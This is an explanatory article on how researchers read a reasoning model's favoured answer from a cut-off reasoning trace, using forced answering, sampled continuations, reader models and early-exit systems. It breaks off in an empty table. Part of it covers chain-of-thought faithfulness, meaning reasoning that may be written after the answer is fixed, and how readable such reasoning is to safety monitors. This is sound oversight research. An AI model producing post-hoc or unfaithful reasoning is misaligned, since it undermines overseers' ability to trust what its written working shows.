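# Reading a language model's current best answer from an unfinished reasoning trace

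## What does it mean for a model to have a current best answer?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. People have practical reasons to find out which answer the model favours partway through. Those who pay for each word of output would like to stop the model once more working no longer changes the answer. Safety researchers who read the working for signs of flawed logic or bad intent would like to know whether the answer was settled long before the text shows it.

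A model's "current best answer" has no single meaning. Researchers look for it by forcing the model to answer immediately, sampling many completions of the unfinished trace, giving the trace to a second model, or training a predictor. These methods measure different things, and some add text or computation that was not part of the original reasoning. So every result leaves some doubt about whether the reasoning model already had the answer or the extraction method produced it.

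### How a reasoning model writes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a probability that this token comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the loop that turns these probabilities into text. Software draws one token in a weighted lottery, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. After "Who directed Fight Club?" the draw may give "David", and the next draw "Fincher". *DoubtLess* (2026) writes the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product over its $n$ tokens:

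$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Because the model chooses each token by a random draw, the same prompt can lead to different texts. How much they differ depends partly on settings the user picks. A low "temperature" makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be chosen, and other settings exclude unlikely tokens altogether.

All the methods rely on the fact that each probability in the formula depends only on the model's fixed weights and the text so far. A researcher can therefore cut a text at any point and restart the model from there as often as needed, without losing any information that would affect the continuation.

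Reasoning models follow a set format in this loop. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) describes it as the question, a special token that opens the thinking, many lines of reasoning, a special token that closes the thinking (the end-of-thinking token), and the answer. The text between the two special tokens is the reasoning trace, which is often more than 5,000 tokens long. A prefix is the part of the trace from its start to a chosen point.

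The model generates the trace and the answer by the same mechanism, but the trace's purpose is to improve the answer that someone will read. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is what those tokens mean when read as English. Some training methods reward only the final answer, so they don't require the tokens to function in the way their English meaning suggests.

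To end a reasoning phase, either the model generates the end-of-thinking token or software inserts it. Software inserts the token when an early-stopping rule picks that point or when the model has used up its token allowance. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models keep reasoning after an inserted token.

### Four quantities

Take a question, a trace of $K$ tokens, and the prefix that consists of its first $k$ tokens.

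The **forced answer**, $F_k(s)$, is the model's completion when a researcher cuts the trace after $k$ tokens and appends a stop prompt $s$, such as the end-of-thinking token and the words "the final answer is". *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) collects a series of forced answers, one before any reasoning and one after each step of the trace. The notation includes $s$ because a different stop prompt can give a different answer.

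The **distribution over eventual answers**, $p_k(a)$, gives the probability that the model ends with answer $a$ when it continues freely from the prefix, with nothing appended. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from 16 continuations per prefix. The original trace's final answer is a single draw from this distribution, so it can differ from the answer that most continuations reach.

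**The answer the text supports for a reader** is written $R_k$. The reader may be a person, but in experiments it is usually a separate language model, called the reader model. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had its reader model pick one of four options, or return "N/A" if the text did not yet point to any. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of medical diagnoses, contrasts its own passive readout, which looks for a diagnosis already in the saved text, with forced answering, an active intervention that tests what the model produces from a prefix. An answer written out in the trace is a stated answer, but a text can also support an answer without stating it, for example by ruling out every other option.

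**The ground-truth answer, $a^*$.** This is the correct answer to the question. It doesn't depend on the trace, so it has no $k$.

The remaining method is to train a predictor, called an answer-prediction head, that takes a prefix and outputs an answer. Its input is either the prefix's text or the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes that text. The answers used as training labels determine which of the four quantities the head estimates.

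### An invented example

In an invented example, a model is asked how many three-digit numbers can be written with the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, using no digit twice. The trace begins with the numbers that contain a zero. The zero cannot come first, so it has two possible places, and the remaining digits can fill the other two in six ways. The trace then reads "That makes 12," and the researcher cuts it off there. The trace has not yet counted the six numbers without a zero, which bring the total to 18.

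A stop prompt at this point yields 12, the only total written so far. Of 16 free continuations, 14 go on to the second case and end at 18, while two skip it and end at 12. A reader model that relies only on the text returns 12, while a head trained on correct answers returns 18.

| Quantity | Notation | What it depends on | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if stopped now | $F_k(s)$ | model, prefix, stop prompt | 12 |
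| Distribution over eventual answers | $p_k(a)$ | model, prefix, sampling settings | 18: 0.875; 12: 0.125 |
| Answer the text supports | $R_k$ | prefix, reader | 12 |
| Ground-truth answer | $a^*$ | question | 18 |

Each of the four methods gave the right result for the quantity it measures. The results seem to conflict only if someone calls all of them "the model's current answer."

The example also shows how a method can go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the reader model finishes the count on its own and returns 18. This answer is correct and matches most of the continuations, but it did not come from the trace. Reader leakage occurs when a reader or a head supplies an answer from its own knowledge of the question in this way. The usual check is a no-trace baseline, which runs the same method on the question without any of the trace. If the method still returns 18, its 18 at the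 cut is no evidence about what the trace had achieved.

Real traces can behave like this. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) describe a problem that asks for the result of starting from 1, applying the function $2^x$ four times and taking the square root. The answer is 256. They cut the trace of a model from the open Qwen3 family a tenth of the way through. All eight free continuations reached 256, but the forced answer was 4, a value that appears halfway through the calculation.

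Usually, though, the answer stays the same throughout a trace. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts the sentences in which a trace proposes an answer and could plausibly stop soon after. Traces averaged about eight such sentences, and in around 87% of cases they all gave the same answer. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, looked at paragraphs that open with a word of doubt such as "Wait" in 1,000 traces of a small Qwen3 model. The forced answer was already right before 42.6% of these paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the check left it unchanged. The four quantities will therefore often coincide, and a method tested only on easy cases may look more trustworthy than it is.

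A model may also have no current answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that almost all traces begin in a stage with no guess above its threshold. Forced answering can hide this. Boppana and colleagues' version compares the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, and one letter normally has the highest probability even when the reasoning has made no progress. Their reader model, by contrast, could answer "N/A".

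Some published measures sound as if they describe only the model but also depend on the correct answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the "commitment point" of a trace as the earliest prefix at which the forced answer equals the reference answer. If the reference answer is not 12, a model whose forced answer is 12 throughout the trace would count as uncommitted, even though its answer never changed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) usefully separates whether the model can give the answer when asked now from whether the answer has become stable, but in both cases it means the correct answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a trace as committed once any one answer holds a high enough probability through to the end, whether or not that answer is correct.

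### Disposition or stored belief

On a modest reading, to say that the model "would answer 12" is to describe a disposition. In the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do something under a condition if it would do it were the condition to hold. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, the model is disposed to output 12 when the stop prompt follows the prefix, and it has a strong tendency to end at 18 without that prompt. These two facts are compatible because they concern different conditions.

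Philosophers have noted a difficulty with this analysis that applies closely to forced answering, which is that a test can create the property it tests for. Suppose a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live. The wire would conduct if touched, but it is dead until then. A stop prompt might work like the device, in that nothing in the model favoured 12 until the prompt triggered the computation that produced it. Some philosophers answer that the wire, with the device attached, really does have the disposition. On that view, the forced answer is a fact about the model together with the stop prompt. David Lewis also required the object to have some intrinsic property that, if it lasted through the test, would help to cause the result. To meet this requirement for a trace, we would have to find something already present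 at the prefix, before the stop prompt, that goes on to help produce the 12.

Free continuation has the same difficulty, because the model can work out the answer after the cut. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed the reasoning entirely and tested two models on problems from AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition. The models still solved 28% and 46% of the problems when they could generate freely, but both scored zero when they had to complete a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is". So a continuation that reaches 18 doesn't prove that the prefix contained 18 in any form.

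A stored belief would be something stronger than a disposition: a state that the model is in at the prefix, that represents the answer as being 12, and that explains its behaviour under many conditions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to read the strength of such beliefs, which philosophers call credences, off token probabilities. One asks the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and adds up the probabilities of every way of assenting, $as(p)$, and of every way of dissenting, $ds(p)$. The credence is the share of assent:

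$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If assent to "the answer is 12" had probability 0.6 and dissent 0.2, the credence would be 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues call this "revealed belief", meaning belief as it shows in responses to questions, and they grant that it fails for a model that can lie. They also point out that something can carry information without believing anything, as snow does when tracks in it carry information about the local wildlife. Similarly, an answer-prediction head that recovers 18 from activations shows only that the activations carry information about 18.

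Keeling and Street reject a formula of the same form because a model can give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, and because the formula has no good way to handle replies such as "probably". Hofweber and colleagues would leave out such hedges, which they treat as comments on the model's own confidence, but that doesn't address the wording problem. Keeling and Street also doubt that counting answers over repeated runs is enough, since the user's sampling settings can make the answers look more or less consistent. They suggest sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, but even then they see no established link between answer frequencies and credences. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their $p_k$ describes the model under those settings.

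An intermediate position credits a system with a belief to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this position for practical purposes, but warns that a change of context easily alters what a language model appears to believe. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about the same uncertain fact and checked whether one hidden number, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict the responses. It predicted them well for the most capable models.

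Smolin and Wilder then asked whether such a belief belongs to the model, meaning its weights, or to an instance, meaning the weights together with the text so far. They had two models reason about each case several times and asked the same question repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. Differences in the preceding reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case. That supports speaking of a *current* answer, one that changes as the trace grows. But the cases were yes-or-no matters, such as whether a player in a game is the werewolf, and a belief about an unfinished sum may be harder to identify. In the invented example, no single belief predicts both the response to the stop prompt and most of the continuations. The belief that the answer is 12 predicts only the former, and the belief that it is 18 predicts only the latter.

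## How is a reasoning model made to answer before it has finished?

In the counting example, forced answering produced 12, although most free continuations ended at 18. The method needs no second model and no training.

### The procedure

Researchers usually apply forced answering to a trace that the model has already completed:

1. Run the model to the natural end of its trace and save the text and the eventual answer.
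2. Split the trace into steps. A step is often a sentence, but some researchers split at line breaks, after a fixed number of tokens or at words such as "Wait".
3. Cut the trace after a chosen step, so that the model's input is the question and the prefix.
4. Append the end-of-thinking token to close the reasoning phase, although some models go on reasoning after it.
5. Append a stop prompt that leaves only the answer to fill in. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses `Therefore, the final answer is \boxed{`. The last part opens a typeset box, where models usually put the result of a maths problem.
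6. Let the model generate the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* takes the most likely token at each position and allows at most 64 tokens.
7. Parse the output by taking the answer out of the box and comparing it with the eventual answer.
8. Return to the original trace and repeat from step 3 at the next cut.

A trace of $n$ steps gives a series of $n+1$ forced answers, $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, called an answer trajectory. $A_0$ comes from an empty trace and is the no-trace baseline. In the counting example, the series might start at 24, the count if a zero could come first, change to 12 when the trace reaches "That makes 12," and end at 18. The researcher generates each forced answer on a separate branch and then discards that branch, so later prefixes contain only the model's original text.

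Answers must be parsed carefully, because a change of notation can look like a change of answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses algebra software to match equal values such as 3/2 and 1.5, and it reduces "(A)" and "A." to the same letter. If the software finds no answer in the output, the step counts as having no guess.

### Reading an option or writing out an answer

When a question has lettered options, the researcher can skip the generation step. After the stop prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The researcher picks out the logits $z_1, \dots, z_M$ of the $M$ option letters and converts them into shares that add up to one:

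$$q_i(a_j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $q_i(a_j)$ is the share of option $a_j$ after step $i$. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this formula after the stop prompt "Final Answer:". One pass through the network at each cut gives the whole distribution over answers.

The formula ignores every token that is not an option letter. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, so it would most likely write another word. The formula turns these into 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. A looks like a clear favourite, although the model would write it only 2% of the time. A stop prompt that ends exactly where the letter belongs reduces this problem because it makes other words unlikely.

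Yu and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's final answer was right, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that wrote short chains of reasoning, typically of fewer than ten lines. They scored each chain by the average share that its final answer held across the cuts. With Qwen2.5-7B on a set of school science questions, a right answer outscored a wrong one in 78% of random pairs. This fell to 65% when the score recorded only whether the final answer had the largest share at each cut. In the seven other combinations of model and test, the drop was three to five percentage points. Recording a forced answer as a single letter therefore discards useful information about how strongly the model favoured it. The method needs access to the logits and a fixed list of answers that begin with different tokens.

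Researchers can also put more than one question to the same prefix, and the answers can settle at different times. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate. After each sentence of the trace, the researchers closed the reasoning phase and asked the model either for its move or for its opponent's strategy, chosen from five options. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the answer about strategy typically settled 40% of the way through the trace, while the choice of move settled only at about 98%.

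In the no-trace baseline, the model correctly identified the opponent in 91% of rounds when that opponent always defected, so a correct answer early in those traces is little evidence of what the reasoning achieved. For the opponent that always cooperated, the baseline was 2%, and the complete trace raised it to 88%.

Answers without lettered options usually take several tokens, and the first may not identify the answer. In one trace from *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, the eventual answer was 49, but 40, 406 and 420 began with the same token, "4". The researcher then has to let the model write the answer out. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* sidesteps the problem in its number tasks by keeping only questions whose answer is a single token. It matches the stop prompt to the format in which the model has to reply:

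| Task | End of the stop prompt | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | `{"answer": "` | Most likely option letter |
| Number | `\boxed{` | Most likely next token |
| Choice of a software tool | Start of a tool call, then `{"name": "` | Name of the tool |
| Web search | Start of a search call, up to the query | Complete query |

The first of these prompts opens an answer field in JSON, a common data format, so that the next token should be the letter. Search queries have no single correct form, so the study converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and counts two queries as the same answer if their lists are similar enough. Researchers keep the wording of a stop prompt fixed throughout a trajectory because it can affect the answer.

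### The origin of the method

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure, which they called "early answering", in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. One worry was that the reasoning might be post hoc, written after the conclusion was fixed, in which case cutting it short should not change the answer.

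Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks and cut each chain after every sentence. They then asked the model for "the single, most likely answer" and read the probabilities of the options. They measured how often a shortened chain led to the same answer as the full one. Their main model was a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant that came before today's reasoning models, and its chains averaged only four sentences.

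How often the chain changed the answer varied widely by task, from less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly elementary science questions to more than 60% on algebra word problems. On a set of logic questions, the chain influenced the answer more than on any other task except algebra, but it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

A second test shows why an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence, had the model rewrite the rest of the chain, and asked for the answer. They scored both tests on a scale where 0 means the answer always matches the original. Scores were higher for mistakes than for cuts on all eight tasks, for example 0.20 against 0.11 on questions about common misconceptions. Some of this difference may come from randomness in the rewriting. But the result suggests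 that a model can reach the same answer without a piece of text and still be influenced by that text when it is present.

Lanham and colleagues presented early answering as a test that can rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and did not claim that passing it proves the reasoning is faithful. They also had no independent way to observe the model's internal process and check the result against it.

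### Answers that start before the reasoning

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (April 2026) applies the test to reasoning models. It covers four sizes of Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, with 500 number problems and 1,000 examples of each of the other three tasks in the table above. The researchers used sentences as steps and looked for the last switch in each trajectory, the final point at which two neighbouring forced answers differ:

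$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

If the answer never changes, they set $t^*$ to $-1$.

Raw trajectories are jumpy. A forced answer may go from C to B for one sentence and then return to C. To remove such blips, the researchers also computed a smoothed trajectory, which accepts a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of steps. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, show how much depends on the task and on the smoothing:

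| Task | Answer never changes (raw / smoothed) | Switches per trace (raw / smoothed) | Tokens after the last switch (raw / smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% / 67% | 3.6 / 0.6 | 555 / 867 |
| Number | 19% / 24% | 7.2 / 1.6 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Web search | 54% / 63% | 0.9 / 0.4 | 148 / 107 |
| Choice of a tool | 98% / 99% | 0.2 / 0.0 | 647 / 856 |

The study's main finding is that answers changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Both figures match the smoothed trajectories. In the raw trajectories, the answer changed in about 37% of examples, and the model wrote 500 to 550 more tokens on average, depending on how one weights the tasks. The tool-choice task also lowers the 32% figure, because the model almost always named the same tool without any reasoning. In the number problems, where one would expect reasoning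 to matter most, the raw answer changed in four out of five cases.

The word "decide" in the title is stronger than the method supports. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded only the leading option at each cut. An $A_0$ of C therefore counts the same whether the model gave C a probability of 0.3 or 0.99, and the model's confidence could rise over a long stretch while the trajectory stays at C. Early stability also doesn't mean that the model can do without the reasoning. When the researchers removed the entire trace, Qwen3-4B lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the number problems.

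A stable answer may also be wrong throughout. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was 5.2%, yet the forced answer never changed in 39% of traces. At least six in seven of those unchanging answers must have been wrong. The trajectory measures only how persistent an answer is under one stop prompt.

### Traces in which reasoning helped

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (June 2026) adds the strength of each forced answer. It tests gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 4 family on two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. At every cut, the researchers recorded the answer and a confidence $p_i$, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. They set a separate threshold for each trace, halfway between the confidence with no reasoning, $p_0$, and the confidence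 with the complete trace, $p_n$:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

If confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, the threshold is 0.55. A step with confidence at or below the threshold is a "no-guess". A step with confidence above it is a "final-guess" if the forced answer matches the one from the complete trace, and a "mid-guess" if it does not. The sentence with the largest single rise in confidence is the commitment boundary.

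This rise was usually abrupt. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, the largest rise was typically about 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the largest rise depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. Traces from gpt-oss-20b that contained a mid-guess were about 690 tokens long, compared with 310 for those that went straight to the final answer. This fits the idea that the model was working through rival answers in the longer traces.

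The researchers call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on a competition maths exam. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the forced answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers there, it stayed the same in 61%. The two tests are not quite comparable, because the second also removed the later text, which might have corrected the errors. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs, so text that the model did not need could still mislead it, as in the 2023 experiment with inserted mistakes.

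All these results come from a selected set of traces. The researchers kept a trace only if the model did not answer correctly without it and the complete trace raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. They also discarded traces in which two different answers shared a first token, as 49 and 420 do, because the confidence score cannot distinguish such answers. This last rule removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma's traces on the competition exam.

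The filter suits a study of how reasoning produces an answer, since it leaves only traces in which reasoning made a difference. But it excludes the many questions that a model gets right with no trace, so the results cannot show how often reasoning is redundant in general. Including those questions would probably make commitment look even earlier. The filter also excludes nearly every trace that ends in a wrong answer, including those in which reasoning leads the model away from a right one. The researchers compare each forced answer with the model's own eventual answer so that correctness will not influence the result, but the filter has already selected the traces by correctness. In traces that end in a wrong answer, the model may commit less abruptly, or at a different point.

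The threshold also guarantees part of the pattern. When a trace raises confidence, $p_0$ lies below the halfway mark and $p_n$ lies above it, so the trace must start as a no-guess and cross the threshold somewhere. The actual findings are how sharply confidence rises and where in the trace it does so.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* acknowledges that its filter favours problems on which reasoning is informative. It also calls the stop prompt a "soft intervention" that may push the model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. Its results therefore describe the answer the model would give if stopped at each step.

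### Stopping early to save computation

Early-exit systems use the same procedure while the model is still writing, to decide when to stop it. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents DEER. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", DEER replaces it with a stop prompt and collects a trial answer. If the average probability of the answer's tokens exceeds 0.95, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise DEER deletes the trial answer and lets the reasoning continue. Across 11 models, it shortened traces by 19% to 80% on average and slightly improved accuracy. Another system, Dynasor-CoT, stops the model once enough forced answers in a row agree. According to *TERMINATOR* (2026), it forces these answers by interrupting the model every 32 or 64 tokens with a prompt that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". *Reasoning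 Without Self-Doubt* (Fu, 2025) credits Dynasor-CoT with savings of up to 29%.

Later work has found weaknesses in both signals. Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) compared two versions of DEER on maths problems and found that the confidence score alone gave lower accuracy than a simpler rule, which stops only if the model generates the end-of-thinking token after the trial answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) argues that repeated agreement shows only that an answer persists, not that the reasoning is finished. The paper examines cases in which the system stopped on a wrong answer, and also finds that the extracted answer varies with the wording of the prompt. It concludes that early agreement reflects a placeholder produced by the prompt, not a settled belief.

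## Why do forced answers and free continuations from the same point disagree?

To check whether a forced answer is only a placeholder, one can let the model continue from the same prefix without the stop prompt and see what it answers. Wang and Zhu did this on a large scale in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, the source of the earlier example in which a model wrote 4 when forced and 256 when left alone. They found that a model often reaches the right answer if it continues freely from a point where it gives a wrong one under a stop prompt. They conclude that the model's state already contains the answer and that the stop prompt keeps the model from giving it. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model has not yet worked out the answer at that point.

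### The two methods side by side

Counting the answers of several free continuations gives an estimate of $p_k(a)$, the distribution over eventual answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define this quantity as an average over every way in which the trace could go on:

$$p_k(a) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q, c_{1:k}) \; p(a \mid q, c_{1:k}, r)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c_{1:k}$ is the prefix and $r$ is a possible remainder of the trace. The method therefore partly measures reasoning that the model has not yet done.

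Wang and Zhu cut each trace at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each cut, they sampled eight free continuations and generated one forced answer by taking the most likely token at every position. They used Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with thinking mode on and off, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from MATH-500 (500 competition-style maths problems), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks, given only to the Qwen3 models). They scored both methods against the correct answer and called a problem "recoverable" at a cut if the continuations reached that answer.

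With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, about 70% of the MATH-500 problems were recoverable from the first 10% of the trace, but the forced answer was right on only 34%. The gap narrowed with later cuts and fell below five points by 70% of the trace.

The paper's abstract instead reports that forcing fails on 42% of the recoverable cases, but the 208 failures are 42% of all 500 problems. They are nearer 60% of the roughly 350 recoverable problems, so the abstract understates the result. The rounded figures also imply that forcing was right on about 30 problems where continuation was not, which is why the gap is 36 points rather than 42.

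The gap also depends on which problems the researchers include. Elsewhere they report a gap of 54 points for the same model and truncation point. That larger figure probably covers only problems the model can solve, where 89% of continuations from the 10% prefix were correct.

This gap can reduce accuracy if a system stops at the first forced answer. When Wang and Zhu simulated such a system, accuracy fell by 41 to 62 percentage points. Their own system samples eight continuations at a cut and stops the main trace if enough of them agree. It shortened the main trace by 70% to 78% and raised accuracy by one to five points, but it had to run the continuations in parallel.

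### What the model writes when forced

In the nested-function problem, applying $2^x$ four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 in turn, so the forced answer, 4, is the value after the second application. In another of Wang and Zhu's cases, an alternating sum, the correct answer was −50 and the forced answer was 50. In a sum such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, a solver who had counted fifty pairs but not yet multiplied by −1, the value of each pair, would have written 50.

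Wang and Zhu sorted the 208 gap cases into three types:

| Type | Share | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | 59% | At most two characters, usually a single number or symbol |
| Intermediate value | 30% | A recognisable result from partway through the calculation |
| Sign or parity error | 11% | The right size with the wrong sign, or a number off by one |

They interpret the short outputs as a reflex to answer at once, triggered by the stop prompt, but an output's length does not show what caused it. Many correct answers to maths problems are only one or two characters long. The forced 4 and the forced 50 are also that short, yet they fit better under the other two headings.

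The intermediate values are evidence against the claim that the model already has the answer. Wang and Zhu themselves attribute the gap in these cases to time, since the model has begun the right calculation and forcing an answer cannot skip to the end of it. If so, the model does not yet have a finished answer for the stop prompt to block.

### What the mathematics can show

Wang and Zhu support their account with a bound on the distance between two distributions: the answers that the model gives when it continues freely, $P_{\text{free}}$, and those that it gives when forced, $P_{\text{forced}}$. The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of answers $A$. The correct answer on its own is one such set, so the bound takes one line:

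$$d_{\text{TV}} = \max_A \left| P_{\text{free}}(A) - P_{\text{forced}}(A) \right| \;\ge\; P_{\text{free}}(a^*) - P_{\text{forced}}(a^*)$$

If continuations are right 89% of the time and forced answers 35%, the distance is at least 0.54, which is just the measured gap in accuracy. This bound would hold whether the stop prompt had suppressed a finished answer, the model had not finished its calculation, or faulty software had misread half of the forced answers. It therefore cannot support Wang and Zhu's description of the distance as a shift that the stop prompt induces.

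The way tokens are chosen can create some distance from the free continuations, even without a stop prompt. In the counting example, a method that always returned the most likely eventual answer would return 18 every time, at a distance of 0.125 from the free continuations. In practice this seems to matter little. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) found that forced answers from a model of 1.5 billion parameters were only 0.7 points more accurate when taking the most likely tokens than when sampling randomly, a difference that could be due to chance.

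There is some evidence that the wording of the stop prompt causes part of the gap between forced answers and free continuations. Wang and Zhu tried five prompts and found a gap with all of them, but its size varied. Their results don't show how much of the gap would remain with an ideal prompt.

A second argument concerns mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Wang and Zhu write $h_k$ for the model's internal state after the prefix and claim that

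$$I(h_k; a^*) \;\ge\; I(\text{continuations}; a^*) \;\ge\; I(\text{forced answer}; a^*)$$

They appeal to the data-processing inequality, by which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. This theorem justifies the first step, because the model produces its continuations from the state $h_k$ and random draws. It does not justify the second step, which requires the forced answer to come from the continuations. The model produces the forced answer on a separate branch, from $h_k$ and a stop prompt, so the theorem does not rank the two methods.

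Forcing did better in some of Wang and Zhu's own data. In a test on 50 MATH-500 problems, forced answers at the halfway point were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.2% for continuations. On problems the model failed to solve in full attempts, 9% to 16% of forced answers were correct.

Information is also different from accuracy. A method that always reversed the sign of a non-zero answer would always be wrong, but anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the correct answer. The first inequality is valid, but we can learn little about reasoning from it. A maths question determines its answer, so a state that preserves the question contains all the information about the answer before the model has done any reasoning.

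### A gap without a hidden answer

Zhou and colleagues supply an identity that shows how the two methods can disagree even if the stop prompt distorts nothing. Let $c_k$ be the probability that the forced answer after $k$ tokens is correct, and $v_k$ the probability that the model's eventual answer will be correct. At the end of the trace, after $K$ tokens, the current answer is the eventual answer and the two probabilities coincide. Any difference at an earlier point must therefore equal the change in $c$ that is still to come, averaged over the possible continuations:

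$$v_k - c_k = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{j=k}^{K-1} (c_{j+1} - c_j) \;\middle|\; \text{prefix} \right]$$

In the counting example, the forced answer at the cut is wrong, so $c_k = 0$, while $v_k$ is about 0.875. The difference is the chance that the model will go on to count the six numbers without a zero. This explanation holds even if the model did not have 18 in any form at the cut.

Like the total-variation bound, the identity holds whatever causes the gap. If a stop prompt suppressed a finished answer early in a trace and did so less later, $c$ would rise as a result and the identity would still hold. The identity therefore does not refute Wang and Zhu, but it means that we cannot tell from a gap alone whether the prompt suppressed a finished answer or the model had not finished the calculation.

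An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows more directly how the two methods respond to the content of the prefix. They chose 90 points at which the small model's forced answer to a maths problem was correct. At each point they inserted a sentence stating that the model had made an error and giving a specific wrong value as the correct answer. Forced answers immediately after the insertion were correct in only 32.2% of cases and repeated the wrong value in 64.4%. Free continuations from the same points still ended correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

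After a vaguer sentence that flagged a mistake without giving a replacement value, 91.7% of forced answers were still correct. Flagging a mistake therefore had little effect by itself, but most forced answers repeated the specific wrong value when one was given. In a free continuation, the model could check that value and reject it.

At many prefixes, the model also isn't ready to give an answer. Zhou and colleagues cut traces at 160 points, closed the reasoning phase with the end-of-thinking token and added no other text. In 69% of cases the model gave no final answer within 220 tokens, and it tended to resume its reasoning. When it did answer, that answer and the ordinary forced answer were either both right or both wrong 86% of the time. So for most of these prefixes, the model needed the wording of the stop prompt to give an answer.

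When the two disagree, it is mostly because the forced answer is wrong and the continuation is right. Zhou and colleagues took the first early point in each trace where the forced answer was correct and sampled four continuations from each of these 379 points. The continuations ended correctly 96.4% of the time, and all four were correct at 348 of the points. This model therefore usually keeps a correct answer as it reasons further, and a wrong forced answer often means that it has not finished reasoning.

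### Would a fresh attempt do as well?

Wang and Zhu's own no-trace baseline poses the most serious problem for their interpretation. They gave Qwen3-32B the MATH-500 problems with no prefix, sampled eight complete attempts at each and took a majority vote. On the problems the model could solve, the vote was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the 10% prefix. The model does almost as well without the prefix, so success from the prefix is poor evidence that the answer was already there.

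A finer test makes the same point. For 50 problems, Wang and Zhu also cut the traces much earlier:

| Share of the trace kept | Continuations correct | Forced answers correct |
|---|---|---|
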